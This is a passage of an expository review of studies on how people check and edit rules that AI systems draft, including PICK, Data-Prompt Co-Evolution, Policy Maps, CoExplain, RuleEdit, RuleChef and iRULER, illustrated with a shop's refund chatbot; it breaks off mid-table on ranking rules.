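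Software can take over part of the reading. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that splits a plain-language document into separate rules, groups related ones and uses a language model to look for conflicts. It found five confirmed inconsistencies in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Formal rules are easier for software to check because they have only one meaning. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports a test in which conventional software found every structural fault planted in sets of rules, whatever the size of the set. When language models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, including one that could never apply, they detected that rule in only 2 or 3 cases out of 10. Neither kind of check would flag the kettle rule for covering the dropped toaster unless the shop had also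 written down that customers can't get a refund for things they broke themselves.

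## Experiments on judging cases instead of rule text

The people who read the robot rules had to think of the losing plan themselves, but software can do that part of the job. A model drafts several versions of a rule, and software looks for cases where the versions would give different results. A person says what should happen in each case, and the person's answers determine which version to keep.

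Suppose the shop's model had drafted three rules after the complaint about the kettle:

- A: Refund any item that a customer reports as damaged.
- B: Refund any item that arrived damaged.
- C: Refund any item that arrived damaged if the customer writes within 90 days of purchase.

| Case | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived cracked and the customer writes on day 41 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
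| The kettle arrived cracked and the customer writes on day 120 | Refund | Refund | No refund |
| The customer dropped the toaster two years ago | Refund | No refund | No refund |

The original complaint doesn't help a manager choose between these rules, because all three lead to the same decision. The other two cases are enough to settle the choice. A manager who would refuse a refund in both has chosen rule C, perhaps without reading it, and didn't have to come up with the dropped toaster case on their own.

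The toaster case appears only because the drafts lead to different answers about it. If the model had written rule A three times in different words, all three drafts would have led to the same answer.

### How PICK chooses between drafts

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, turned this idea into a tool called PICK. It works with formal rules, which accept or reject every possible case. If $L(A)$ is the set of cases that rule A accepts, the cases that separate A from B are

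$$L(A)\setminus L(B) \quad \text{and} \quad L(B)\setminus L(A)$$

that is, the cases that only A accepts and the cases that only B accepts. One of these sets can be empty. Every refund that rule C allows is also allowed by rule A, for instance, so only A can supply a separating case. PICK then shows one case that both rules accept and one that only the broader rule accepts.

The user starts by describing the rule in plain English, and a model drafts about four formal versions. PICK groups drafts that accept exactly the same cases, then shows the user two cases at a time. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure, which has no effect on the votes. Each verdict counts for all the drafts at once:

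- If the user accepts a case, every draft that accepts it gets a vote for, and every other draft gets a vote against.
- If the user rejects a case, every draft that accepts it gets a vote against, and the other drafts get nothing.

PICK eliminates a draft after two votes against it. The last remaining draft also needs at least one vote in its favour, so it can't win just because the user disliked what the other drafts accepted.

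PICK eliminates a draft only after two votes against it, which allows for one mistaken vote. In early trials, a single vote was enough to eliminate a draft, and many people ended up with no drafts. Raising the threshold to two reduced the share of people left with none by an average of 27%. If two drafts differ on only one possible case, PICK lowers the threshold to one, because a second vote is impossible.

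### A worked example with file paths

Prasad and colleagues demonstrate PICK by requesting a pattern that recognises Unix file paths, the text that gives a file's location on a computer. The model drafts four patterns, R1 to R4. In the table, "2–1" means two votes for and one against.

| Round | Text shown | User's verdict | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | Accept | 1–0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–0 |
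| 1 | `../a/` | Accept | 1–1 | 1–1 | 0–2, out | 2–0 |
| 2 | `/a` | Accept | 2–1 | 1–2, out | 0–3 | 3–0 |
| 2 | `//` | Reject | 2–2, out | 1–2 | 0–3 | 3–0 |

R1 and R4 accept `/a/a`, so they each get a vote for, while R2 and R3 each get a vote against. Only R2 and R4 accept `../a/`, so R3 gets its second vote against and is eliminated. In the second round, the verdict on `/a` eliminates R2. The user then rejects `//`, which only R1 accepts, and R4 is left. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated drafts because the user can change an earlier verdict, which may bring a draft back.

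The last verdict is debatable, because Linux treats `//` as a valid path. If the user had accepted that path, R1 and R4 would each have had three votes for and one against, and PICK would have shown more cases. The method finds the draft that fits the user's verdicts, so it can't correct a user who is wrong about the facts.

Sometimes the user's verdicts rule out every draft. The user may have misjudged a case, all the drafts may be wrong, or the user may not have a consistent idea of what they want. PICK then lets the user rewrite the description and applies the earlier verdicts to the new drafts. A reviewer who reads a single draft has to notice any fault unaided.

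### Choosing from a list compared with judging cases

The researchers tested PICK online with people who had some programming experience. In the first study, the rules were regular expressions, which are text patterns that software uses to check, for example, whether a date is in the right format. In the second, they were access policies, which determine who may do what to which file or machine. Companies use similar policies to limit what AI agents can do, but the policies in the study covered teachers, accountants and system administrators.

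Each study had three groups of 50 people. The first group read a list of drafts and either chose one, said none was correct, or said they were unsure. The second group judged cases with the list in view, and the third judged cases without seeing the drafts. The table shows the percentage of people who got each problem right.

| Problem | Chose from a list | Judged cases, drafts visible | Judged cases, drafts hidden |
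|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates (no correct draft) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The two groups that judged cases did better than the group that chose from a list in all 14 comparisons, and 8 of the differences were statistically significant. Across the seven problems, they averaged 64% and 69%, compared with 42% for the other group. A strict correction for making 14 comparisons would leave only the results for strings and dates significant. But if judging cases had no effect, it would be surprising for all 14 differences to favour it.

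In the string problem, the pattern had to match strings of a's and b's, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. Of the 50 people who chose from a list, 19 picked `((a|b)b)+`, which matches only strings with an even number of letters and so wrongly rejects "aba". This error is easy to overlook when reading the pattern, but not when the tool shows "aba" and people have to decide whether it should match.

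### When every draft is wrong

Participants weren't told that every draft for the date problem was wrong. In the group that chose from a list, 32 of 50 people picked a draft, 5 were unsure, and 13 correctly answered that none was right. The most popular draft, which 19 people chose, accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January.

Thirteen people in this group said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, but none of them got both the string problem and the date problem right.

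About two thirds of the people who judged cases correctly eliminated every date draft. But the date problem favours PICK, because careless verdicts also tend to eliminate every draft, so someone who clicked at random would often have been scored as correct. Without the date problem, the averages are 63% and 69% for judging cases and 44% for choosing from a list, so most of the advantage remains.

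The access policies show a drawback of judging cases. Each problem had a correct draft, but people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to end up with no policy as people who chose from a list. In effect, they raised a false alarm by rejecting a sound rule. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was significant. They point out that people who chose from a list tended to get a slightly wrong policy instead, which might go unnoticed for some time. For a policy that controls refunds or customer data, having to start again is usually less harmful than using a slightly wrong policy. For a rule about greetings, starting again might just waste the manager's time.

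The wrong policies were all similar to the correct one. For each problem, the researchers had a model write a policy, checked it and used it as the correct answer. They altered it to produce a broader policy, a narrower one and one that only partly overlapped with it. Real drafts might differ more and be easier to tell apart, or they might all share a mistake.

### Whether reviewers should also see the drafts

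Showing the drafts next to the cases made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on any of the seven problems. The biggest gap was on the problem about times, where people got 66% right with the drafts visible and 84% with them hidden. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but groups of 50 are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

In each of the two groups that judged patterns by cases, 44 of 50 people still said the list of drafts was useful or would have been. But only 2 of the 14 experienced users who hadn't seen the list said, after looking back at the problems, that they would have confidently chosen a draft for every problem without trying it on examples.

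The published version of PICK lets users decide whether to see the drafts. That seems sensible, since a reviewer might notice something in the wording that none of the cases shows. Seeing the drafts would also help a reviewer choose between two that accept the same cases, because one may be much easier to maintain.

### Novices and temporal logic

A third study used linear temporal logic, a relative of the language in the robot experiments. One task was to find the formula for an English sentence about two lights: every time the red one is on, the blue one must be on at that moment or later. The correct formula and a tempting wrong one are

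$$\mathbf{G}(\text{red} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{blue}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{red} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{blue}$$

Without the $\mathbf{G}$, the formula covers only the first moment. If the red light is off at the start and comes on later, the sequence satisfies the wrong formula even if the blue light never comes on. Participants saw sequences of coloured lights like this one and decided whether each fitted the English sentence. They never saw the formulas, and the researchers didn't assume they knew temporal logic.

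Fifty people did three such tasks and ended up with the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies by Greenman and colleagues, people trained in the logic got the same tasks right 43% and 44% of the time.

This comparison is much weaker than the ones with patterns and policies. The trained people had to write the formulas themselves, while PICK's users chose among three, seven or nine that always included a correct answer. Someone who guessed would get the task about red and blue lights right a third of the time. People were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the studies took place at different times. Most of PICK's advantage came from one task, in which the red light had to be on exactly once. On the other two, PICK's users did not differ significantly from the trained people. A fairer test would ask trained people to choose from the same list of formulas.

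The study shows that people can often pick the right formula in a language they may not be able to read. If the shop used a service that translates its returns policy into formal logic, the manager could check the translation by judging refund cases. But a success rate of 56% would leave many wrong rules in place.

Judging cases also takes some effort. People who found the right formula needed a median of 8 verdicts with three drafts, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. If the shop's manager needed 8 verdicts for each of 40 rules and spent 15 seconds on each verdict, the 320 verdicts would take 80 minutes. The researchers didn't report how long people took, because online participants may have been doing other things at the same time.

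### Which rules the method can handle

PICK needs a language in which software can work out exactly which cases one rule accepts and another rejects. The software must also be able to generate examples of those cases that are simple enough for a person to judge.

Access policies suit the method well because a policy may be hundreds of lines long, but a request always consists of a person, an action and a thing, plus a few facts about them. For example, a reviewer can read "A teaching assistant who is also a student wants to grade a submitted assignment" in a few seconds. The method would also work for the shop's refund limit if the limit were a formal check on the refund tool. Each case would then consist of a date, an amount and the condition of the item.

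Database queries are harder because software can't always determine whether one query covers everything another does, and because a query's result depends on the data. Prasad and colleagues discuss an earlier system that showed people the results of competing queries on small databases. People still had trouble judging results that involved calculations. A rule such as "Flag customers whose returns are well above average" would cause the same difficulty, because a manager can't tell from one customer's record whether the flag is right.

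The choice of drafts matters in any language. If a model takes "arrived damaged" to include a crushed box around an intact kettle, it may do so in all its drafts. PICK generates cases from disagreements between drafts, so it would then not generate that one. Prasad and colleagues suggest using different models, asking one model several times, or altering a draft to reflect mistakes people are known to make. PICK can also show extra cases that the model or the user suggests.

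Asking for the same rule in different formal languages might also reveal hidden assumptions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise that a model formalised using two languages. Drafts in the same language mostly agreed, but drafts in different languages differed on how to treat an empty word. The exercise hadn't specified this, so it was a question for the user. The researchers found this single example while looking through their results, and they leave for future work how often such disagreements point to a real ambiguity.

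### Ordinary-language rules and before-and-after comparisons

Most of the shop's rules are sentences in a prompt, and no software can calculate exactly which cases a rule like "Apologise when an item arrives damaged" covers. A model therefore has to think of revealing cases and apply the rule to them, both of which PICK does by calculation, and the model can make mistakes at either step.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool for revising a chatbot's instructions by judging its answers. A model reads the current instructions and writes messages meant to be difficult. The user marks each answer as correct or incorrect and, for an incorrect one, gives a reason or picks one of two suggestions. The model then writes three similar messages to test whether the reason applies more widely. After the user has judged those, the model drafts a change to the instructions,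 which the user can accept, edit or reject.

Every judged case goes into a permanent test set. Whenever the instructions change, the tool reruns the saved cases and shows the old and new answers side by side. If the shop's manager added the kettle rule, the reply about the cracked kettle would change from a refusal to a refund, as intended. If somebody had saved the case of the dropped toaster, that reply would also change, and the manager would see the mistake before any customer did.

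Simulations suggest that the choice of cases matters a lot. Lee and Kahng created artificial users with fixed standards for moderating online comments, such as one who rejects any insult or profanity. When a model wrote typical comments, the moderation model got only 3% of them wrong by the user's standards. With the tool's method for finding hard cases, it got 64% wrong. Asking the model to write comments that would provoke failures raised the figure to 50%, but those comments were less likely to be ones the moderation model got wrong by the standards of at least one of the four artificial users. A manager who tries a new rule on a few ordinary messages may therefore see nothing wrong with it.

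The tool's method for improving the instructions was less impressive. On 20 real comments, with only two possible answers for each, accuracy rose from 41% to 59% over eight rounds of corrections, and most of the gain came in the first round. The artificial users making the corrections were always correct and consistent. In a separate single-round test, accuracy was 50% with the reasons and similar cases and 43% without them.

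### What people achieved with generated cases

Lee and Kahng also tested the tool with 16 university students. Each student had up to ten minutes to write moderation instructions for a campus forum and up to ten for a restaurant review site, using the full tool for one and a plain editor for the other. The plain editor let them write test comments and see how the model handled them, but it offered no AI help with cases, reasons or wording. Afterwards, each student judged 20 real comments, and the researchers checked whether the model made the same decisions when it followed the student's instructions.

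| Measure | Full tool | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the student's own decisions (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of saved test cases | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Test cases that exposed a wrong decision | 52% | 27% |
| Average length of instructions, in words | 111 | 81 |
| Students who included concrete examples in the instructions | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.024). It is more informative than the students' satisfaction with the tool or the length of their instructions, because it shows that the instructions came closer to producing the decisions the students wanted on comments they hadn't used for testing.

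The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging cases, because the full tool also drafted reasons and instructions. A better comparison would offer drafted instructions to everyone and generated cases to only half. The students also judged the 20 comments just after using the tool. Since grading answers can change people's criteria, judging cases may have changed what the students wanted as well as what they wrote.

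Another model speeds up the before-and-after comparison by guessing which new answers are correct, based on the user's earlier verdicts, and the user can overrule it. One student found its judgements often right but worried that some people "might give up on thinking for themselves". If the manager only glances at these guesses, he or she is again just approving a model's suggestions, with no more protection than before. Students also complained that the generated comments were too similar, and one expected the growing test set to become a burden. That student suggested hiding cases whose answers hadn't changed, which would also make the changed ones easier to spot.

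### Mapping the cases a rule affects

The cases can also come from records of what a system has done. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) presents Policy Projector, a tool that displays each record as a dot and places similar records close together. The user defines concepts, such as "medical advice" or "endorsement", and a model decides which records contain them. A rule then specifies an action for records that contain certain concepts. For example, if a reply contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the model should remove the endorsement and name its source.

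Before adopting a rule, the user can see which records it affects and how the answers would change. In one test by Lam and colleagues, a model had to summarise a message about the Falkland Islands. Its original summary presented the islands as part of Argentina. After the researchers used five examples to adjust the model to avoid bias on disputed territories, the summary mentioned only that the sender had written about Argentina's claim. A reviewer can judge that difference more easily than the phrase "preserve neutrality".

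Twelve AI safety specialists at Apple, where most of the research team worked, tried the tool in one-hour sessions. They used 400 emails and text messages, each with a model-written summary. Before using the map, they looked for gaps in a list of harm categories, and four of them found none. With the map, all twelve found gaps they hadn't noticed before. They wrote 24 rules, and eleven of the twelve specialists found the tool helpful for writing them.

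The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the rules led to better summaries. The specialists spent more time looking for gaps once they had the map, which may explain some of the new gaps they found. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't support firm conclusions about outcomes and recommend a controlled experiment.

A separate test better shows whether software can help find missing rules. Lam and colleagues took records that people had sorted into 18 categories of harm, hid 8 of the categories and had a model suggest what was missing. It recovered 40% of the hidden categories in one attempt and 73% over three. That would be a useful start, but the model repeatedly missed adult content and misinformation, and it can only suggest topics that appear in the records. If no customer has yet asked about returning a present, the shop's map would have no dots for it.

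Before-and-after comparisons also depend on how well the model applies the concepts. For ten concepts that the specialists had defined, it judged 86% of the sampled records correctly. But only 67% of the records it matched to a concept belonged there, according to the researcher who checked them. A reviewer who sees irrelevant records might narrow a sound rule to exclude them, when the model had in fact misapplied the rule.

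Records that the model misses are a bigger problem because the reviewer doesn't see them. Lam and colleagues report that the model found 99% of the records that belonged to a concept, but this figure is probably too high. For each concept, they checked on average only about 18 of the nearly 390 records that the model had left out. If 1% of the records it left out belonged, it would have missed about 4 for every 8 it found, and such a small sample would usually contain none of them. In the shop, the model might not recognise "the blender came in two pieces" as a report of damage. The comparison would then leave that customer out, and the manager could approve the rule without learning that the chatbot would not apply it to that customer.

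## Experiments on what people's edits do to rules

An edit can repair a faulty rule, but it can also spoil a sound one. In the calculation for the shop, the first manager objected to 30% of the 6 faulty rules and 5% of the 34 sound ones. Suppose this manager rewrites those rules instead of rejecting them, and that every rewrite repairs a faulty rule but spoils a sound one. The shop then ends up with

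$$\underbrace{6 \times 0.70}_{\text{missed}} + \underbrace{34 \times 0.05}_{\text{spoiled}} = 4.2 + 1.7 = 5.9$$

faulty rules, hardly fewer than the 6 it started with. A real manager would probably spoil fewer, but the shop can only find out by scoring the rules before and after editing. Someone also has to choose how to score them, and edits that look good by one measure can look bad by another.

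### Half an hour with machine-learned rules

Other kinds of machine learning drafted rules before language models did. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) tested RulesLearner, a tool that helps engineers find sentences about communication in business contracts. Each learned rule was a list of conditions, for example that the verb is in the past tense and appears in a certain dictionary. Engineers could sort the rules by performance, approve or discard them, and add or drop conditions. When they dropped a condition, the tool showed examples of the extra sentences the rule now matched.

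Six engineers who specialise in such rules took part. Four spent about 30 minutes working with the learned rules, and two wrote rules from scratch in a similar interface. Yang and colleagues then tested the resulting rules on contracts from other companies. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a set of rules finds most of the relevant sentences and few irrelevant ones.

| Source of the result | F1 score |
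|---|---|
| Four engineers with learned rules | 0.55, 0.39, about 0.35 and 0.11 |
| One engineer of similar experience, from scratch | 0.22 |
| One engineer with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its settings |

Three of the four did better than the colleague of similar experience, but one colleague is a very small comparison group. The four averaged 0.35 (this follows from the reported average), slightly less than the neural network.

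The reported gain over the network comes from pooling the rules of three engineers at a time. Three of the four possible teams scored 0.55 and the other scored 0.42. The engineer who scored 0.55 alone is in all but one of the four teams, so that person's rules may explain the teams' success. The paper gives the average gain as 35.58% to 43.72%, but those digits are the network's range of F1 scores. The teams' scores imply a gain of 18% to 45%.

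The engineer who scored 0.11 had reached 0.78 on the training contracts, and the tool displayed that training score the whole time. Yang and colleagues suspect that she knew too little about this category of sentence and adjusted her rules to raise the displayed score. The shop's manager could make the same mistake by adjusting a rule until it handled all of last month's complaints correctly.

The study doesn't show whether the engineers improved the learned rules, because it didn't compare their versions with the rules they started from.

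### Turning a person's rule into a network

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, a tool that uses data to improve rules people have written. Each rule is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that each compare a number with a threshold. CoExplain converts the tree into a neural network, trains it, and converts it back into a tree.

Suppose the shop refunds damaged items without asking for a photo if the customer writes within 90 days and the item cost at most $100. CoExplain would represent each condition as a unit in the network:

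$$p = \sigma(90 - \text{days}) \qquad q = \sigma(100 - \text{price})$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. So $p$ is close to 1 well before the deadline, 0.5 on day 90 and close to 0 well after it. The next layer combines the two conditions:

$$p \text{ and } q = \max(0,\ p+q-1)$$

The result is about 1 if both conditions hold and about 0 if only one does. When several routes through the flowchart lead to the same answer, the network adds their values and caps the total at 1. The 90 and the 100 are now numbers in the network that training can change.

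The user chooses how much the training may change. In the cautious mode, it adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. In the other mode, it can also add, remove and rearrange questions. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

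The first term measures wrong predictions on the data, the second measures disagreement with the predictions of the user's rule, and the third measures how many edits separate the new flowchart from the user's. Two sliders set the weights $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$, and when both are zero, only the first term applies.

The final flowchart shown to the user only approximates the network. In the experiment, the two agreed on about 97% of predictions, so even someone who read the flowchart carefully would occasionally have been wrong about what the network did.

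### Opposite results on two sets of data

Chen and colleagues tested CoExplain with 43 people from a university on three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. To imitate a reviewer whose knowledge differs from what the AI has learned, they divided each dataset into two parts with different patterns. They trained the AI on one part and used the other to produce a guideline, which they gave to participants as background knowledge.

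One group could only read the AI's rules. A second group wrote and edited rules by hand, and a third did so with CoExplain's suggestions.

| | AI's rules, read only | Edited by hand | Edited with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the AI's | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

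The hand-edited rules were 19 points less accurate than the AI's on the first measure and 22 points more accurate on the second. A company choosing between them would have to know which dataset resembles its future cases. CoExplain's suggestions helped on both measures and halved the editing time. The advantage on the guideline's data varied a lot between tasks, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

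The participants who could edit started with the guideline, and their rules ended up only about three edits away from it. The experiment therefore compares the AI's rules with rules that people built from a guideline, rather than two versions of the same draft. It shows that people can add their knowledge to a system through edits, but some participants may have mostly copied the guideline.

People accepted about 90% of CoExplain's changes, but the researchers hadn't included any deliberately bad ones to see whether people would reject them. One pharmacy student accepted a new threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar, though unfamiliarity also makes mistakes harder to spot. Another participant gave in after the software repeatedly removed age from the house-price rule, saying "maybe I should just follow the AI and see." Others objected, for example when a suggestion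 dropped bedrooms and bathrooms.

### Accuracy and the right to decide

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students write rules for the same three tasks. The students could see how accurate their rules were and had a more accurate guideline rule to work from. Most still preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic."

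This preference can simply make rules less accurate. The price of a house is a fact, so a rule that predicts it badly is a bad rule, however sensible it seems to its author. When the rule predicts heart disease, the author's attachment to a theory could harm a patient. Few of the students had any medical training, so there is little reason to think they knew something that was missing from the data.

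Other rules are legitimately their author's to decide. A refund deadline is a choice, and no data can show that 90 days is the wrong one. Suppose the shop's staff have often paid refunds on day 95 out of kindness. Software trained on their decisions would move the deadline to 95 days. The new deadline would be more accurate only in the sense that it better predicts what the staff did, and the owner may still want 90.

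Cases where the two rules disagree can help distinguish these situations. The shop could show the manager a case where a customer writes on day 95 and ask what should happen. If the manager wants to refuse the refund, keeping the 90-day rule is a policy decision. If the manager would pay but still insists on the 90-day rule, the rule gives a result that the manager thinks is wrong. The manager also needs the authority to make the policy decision. A support manager may be free to choose how the chatbot greets customers but not how long they have to return a kettle.

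### Edits that help one case and harm others

People usually edit a rule with a single case in mind, so they may not know how the edit affects other cases. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo studied a tool that shows users an edit's effects before they save it. The 21 participants were health professionals and students who reviewed an AI's assessments of stroke patients' arm movements. The rules compared measurements from a video with thresholds, and participants could select rules and change the thresholds. The software then combined the rules' outputs with the neural network's, without retraining the network.

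Everyone tried two versions of the preview. Both forecast how the edit would change performance, and one also showed a map of how patients' positions relative to one another would shift.

| Average change in performance from the original model | Forecast only | Forecast and map |
|---|---|---|
| For the patient the edit was made for | +11.5% | +36.4% |
| When edits were applied across patients | +2.4% | −5.1% |

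People using the map made edits that were much better for the individual patient but worse for patients in general. The kettle rule has the same problem, so a manager previewing an edit should look at other customers' cases as well as the one that prompted it.

The gains for individual patients should be interpreted with some caution. Participants edited rules for cases that the AI had got wrong or that they disagreed with, which left plenty of room for improvement. Some of the gain may also come from adding any rules to the network, edited or not. Since both versions included a forecast, the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

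Rules also helped the same participants judge individual assessments. When the screen highlighted conflicts between the AI's assessment and the rules, people rejected 62% of the wrong assessments, compared with 42% without the highlights, and 5% of the correct ones, compared with 12%. The signal-detection measure $d'$ rose from about 1.0 to 2.0, so people became better at telling correct assessments from wrong ones rather than just rejecting more of them. However, each person saw only four wrong assessments per version.

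Unlike RulesLearner and RuleEdit, RuleChef uses a language model to draft its rules. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write text patterns that find personal information in court decisions. They then read the patterns and wrote one-sentence comments on three of them. For example, the pattern for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, so they told the model never to match numbers of that form. A model then revised the rules in 92 seconds.

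The F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100, a large improvement but still a poor result. The other two types of information the researchers had commented on gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, and one type they had not commented on lost 2.7. Results varied by about 3 points between runs even for the more regular types, so only the improvement for quantities is clearly more than chance. This is evidence that a well-aimed comment can repair a drafted rule, but the test doesn't measure how often other people would find the fault, because the researchers knew the system and chose the faults themselves.

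RuleChef also has a safeguard that needs no human judgement. It tests each revision on examples the model didn't see while revising, and keeps the revision only if the overall score doesn't fall or the rules make fewer wrong matches. Without this check, repeated revision by the model lowered the F1 score for dates, codes and quantities from 74.2 to 63.2. With the check, the score was 83.5. These results come from single runs, but the shop could test human edits in the same way, by setting aside 50 cases with known answers and asking for a second opinion whenever an edit made the results worse.

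### A checkpoint for edited rules

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal review step. The system asks about a person's preferences before recommending investments, starting from rules about what different groups of investors tend to want. Software derives these rules from a survey. For instance, if investors aged 55 and over have much shorter planning horizons than average, and 80% of them fall below the average, the software proposes a rule with a confidence of 0.8. A language model then writes the rule as one English sentence.

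A developer has to accept, edit or drop each rule before it can affect a recommendation. The software checks every edit before saving it. The rule must refer to a preference that exists in the system, each condition must test for a value above or below its threshold, and the threshold, confidence and strength must lie between 0 and 1. If an edit fails, the developer gets an explanation.

Such checks catch malformed rules but not bad ones. If a developer types 0.08 instead of 0.8, or "above" instead of "below", the rule still passes all of them. In the shop, a similar check might reject a deadline of −90 days but accept one of 900 days.

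GUIDE also records whether the developer accepted, edited or dropped each rule. A company would have to store the reviewer's name and the earlier wording as well to know who changed what and to work out later whether a fault came from the draft or the edit.

The most useful part of the design may be a display of the approved rules' combined effect. Because the rules have a formal structure, software can work out which groups of investors would trigger which rules and flag conflicts and redundancies. A reviewer who approves rules one at a time can easily miss these problems.

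So far, the checkpoint is only a design. Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE's recommendations with simulated investors but didn't measure whether a developer's changes improved the recommendations.

### How experts revise a rubric

The criteria in a rubric need a different kind of editing, because a criterion can be true and still be hard to grade. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts revised the rubrics for a Microsoft test of how well AI systems understand office documents. The test's 120 expert-level questions have 5,414 criteria in total. A language model first flags criteria that may be faulty. An expert makes one of five decisions about each flagged criterion, and then an independent reviewer reruns the model's check and deals with whatever it still flags. A rubric typically needs two or three rounds.

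| Decision | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The model flagged a sound criterion | No change |
| Modify | The criterion is unclear or too demanding | "Downloads should be blocked" now says which documents and devices it means |
| Split | It contains two separate claims | A criterion giving two reasons why a method removes little carbon becomes two criteria |
| Merge | Several criteria differ only in a detail | Criteria about untrusted devices and unmanaged devices become one |
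| Delete | It repeats the question or grades presentation | A criterion asks for the size of a board that the question has already given |

Splitting and merging criteria also change the scores, because the benchmark's main measure counts every criterion equally. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria and fails one containing two claims scores 90%. If an expert splits that criterion and the answer fails both halves, it scores 9 out of 11, or 82%, although neither the answer nor the expert's opinion of it has changed.

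The experts concentrate on what the model has flagged, so a fault the model misses could remain after every round. The revised examples look easier to grade, but examples can't show how much the revisions improved the scores. Experts with about ten years' experience on average, rather than a model, wrote the original criteria. If even their criteria needed several rounds, a model's draft may well need some too.

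### When a model grades the edited rubric

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, ran an experiment in which 36 people wrote rubrics for advertisements and student speeches. A language model scored each rubric and gave feedback, and people revised until they were satisfied. The researchers divided them into three groups of 12:

- People in one group saw a total score and a general comment.
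- Those in another saw separate scores for three qualities of a good rubric, such as whether its levels were distinct.
- The iRULER group also got explanations of the scores and could ask for an improved rubric, which they could adopt with one click.

The groups without iRULER could ask a chatbot for suggestions. Their final rubrics scored 78.4 out of 100 with the general comment and 79.7 with the separate scores, compared with 86.3 for the iRULER group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much control people felt they had.

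However, a language model also did the final grading, using the same criteria as in the feedback. People in the iRULER group could adopt a rubric that the model had written to meet those criteria, so their high grades are unsurprising. The iRULER group still led by about 6 points when the grading didn't use those criteria, but a model gave those grades too. In a separate experiment, two English tutors largely agreed with the model's total scores for essays, but they didn't grade any rubrics.

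The experiment also did not test an unedited, model-written rubric, which might have scored as well as the ones people worked on, or better. The result shows that more detailed feedback helped people get higher scores from the model, but not whether their rubrics would grade advertisements and speeches more accurately.

A smaller test with six people comes closer to that question. Each person wrote a rubric, used it to grade a text and then revised it, about twice on average. The average score the model gave their rubrics rose by 7.5 points from the first version to the last. One person noticed that the criterion for organisation was also affecting grammar and decided to limit it to structure.

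### Which studies scored the unedited draft

Only some of this work can show what editing adds to a draft.

| Study | Source of the draft | Who made the changes | Comparison with the unedited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Machine learning | Four engineers | None |
| Chen and colleagues | A guideline given to participants | 28 people from a university | With the AI's rules, not with the guideline |
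| Lee and Teo | Rules with learned thresholds | 21 health professionals and students | With the original model |
| Kovács and colleagues | A language model | The researchers commented and a model revised | Yes |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Machine learning | A developer, in the design | None |
| Shaik and colleagues | Experts | Experts | Examples of wording only |
| Bai and colleagues | Participants with AI help | The same participants | First and last versions in the six-person test, scored by a model |

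Therefore, the only direct comparison that used rules drafted by a language model is the one in which the researchers commented on three of their own system's rules. Other teams, such as Xiao and colleagues and Tkachenko and colleagues, recommend human editing but have not measured it.

A better experiment would give several managers the same drafts, some sound and some faulty, and keep an unedited copy. The shop's owner would decide the right outcome for a set of cases beforehand, and the researchers would score the edited and unedited versions on those cases. They would need to count repaired and spoiled rules separately, because a manager who repairs three rules and spoils three others leaves the total unchanged, as does a manager who makes no edits.

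## Public exercises in ranking rules and values

Two sound rules can call for different replies to the same customer. When the shop's chatbot tells an angry customer that the 90 days are over, the most exact statement of the policy may not be the kindest reply. Editing either rule wouldn't settle this, so somebody has to decide which rule matters more. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, have each asked between 500 and about 1,000 members of the public to help make such decisions.

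### What a ranking tells a system to do

Suppose the manager puts three rules in order of importance, and a model grades two possible replies on each rule from 0 to 1.

| Rule, most important first | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| State the refund policy exactly | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Be kind | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Be brief | 0.2 | 0.9 |

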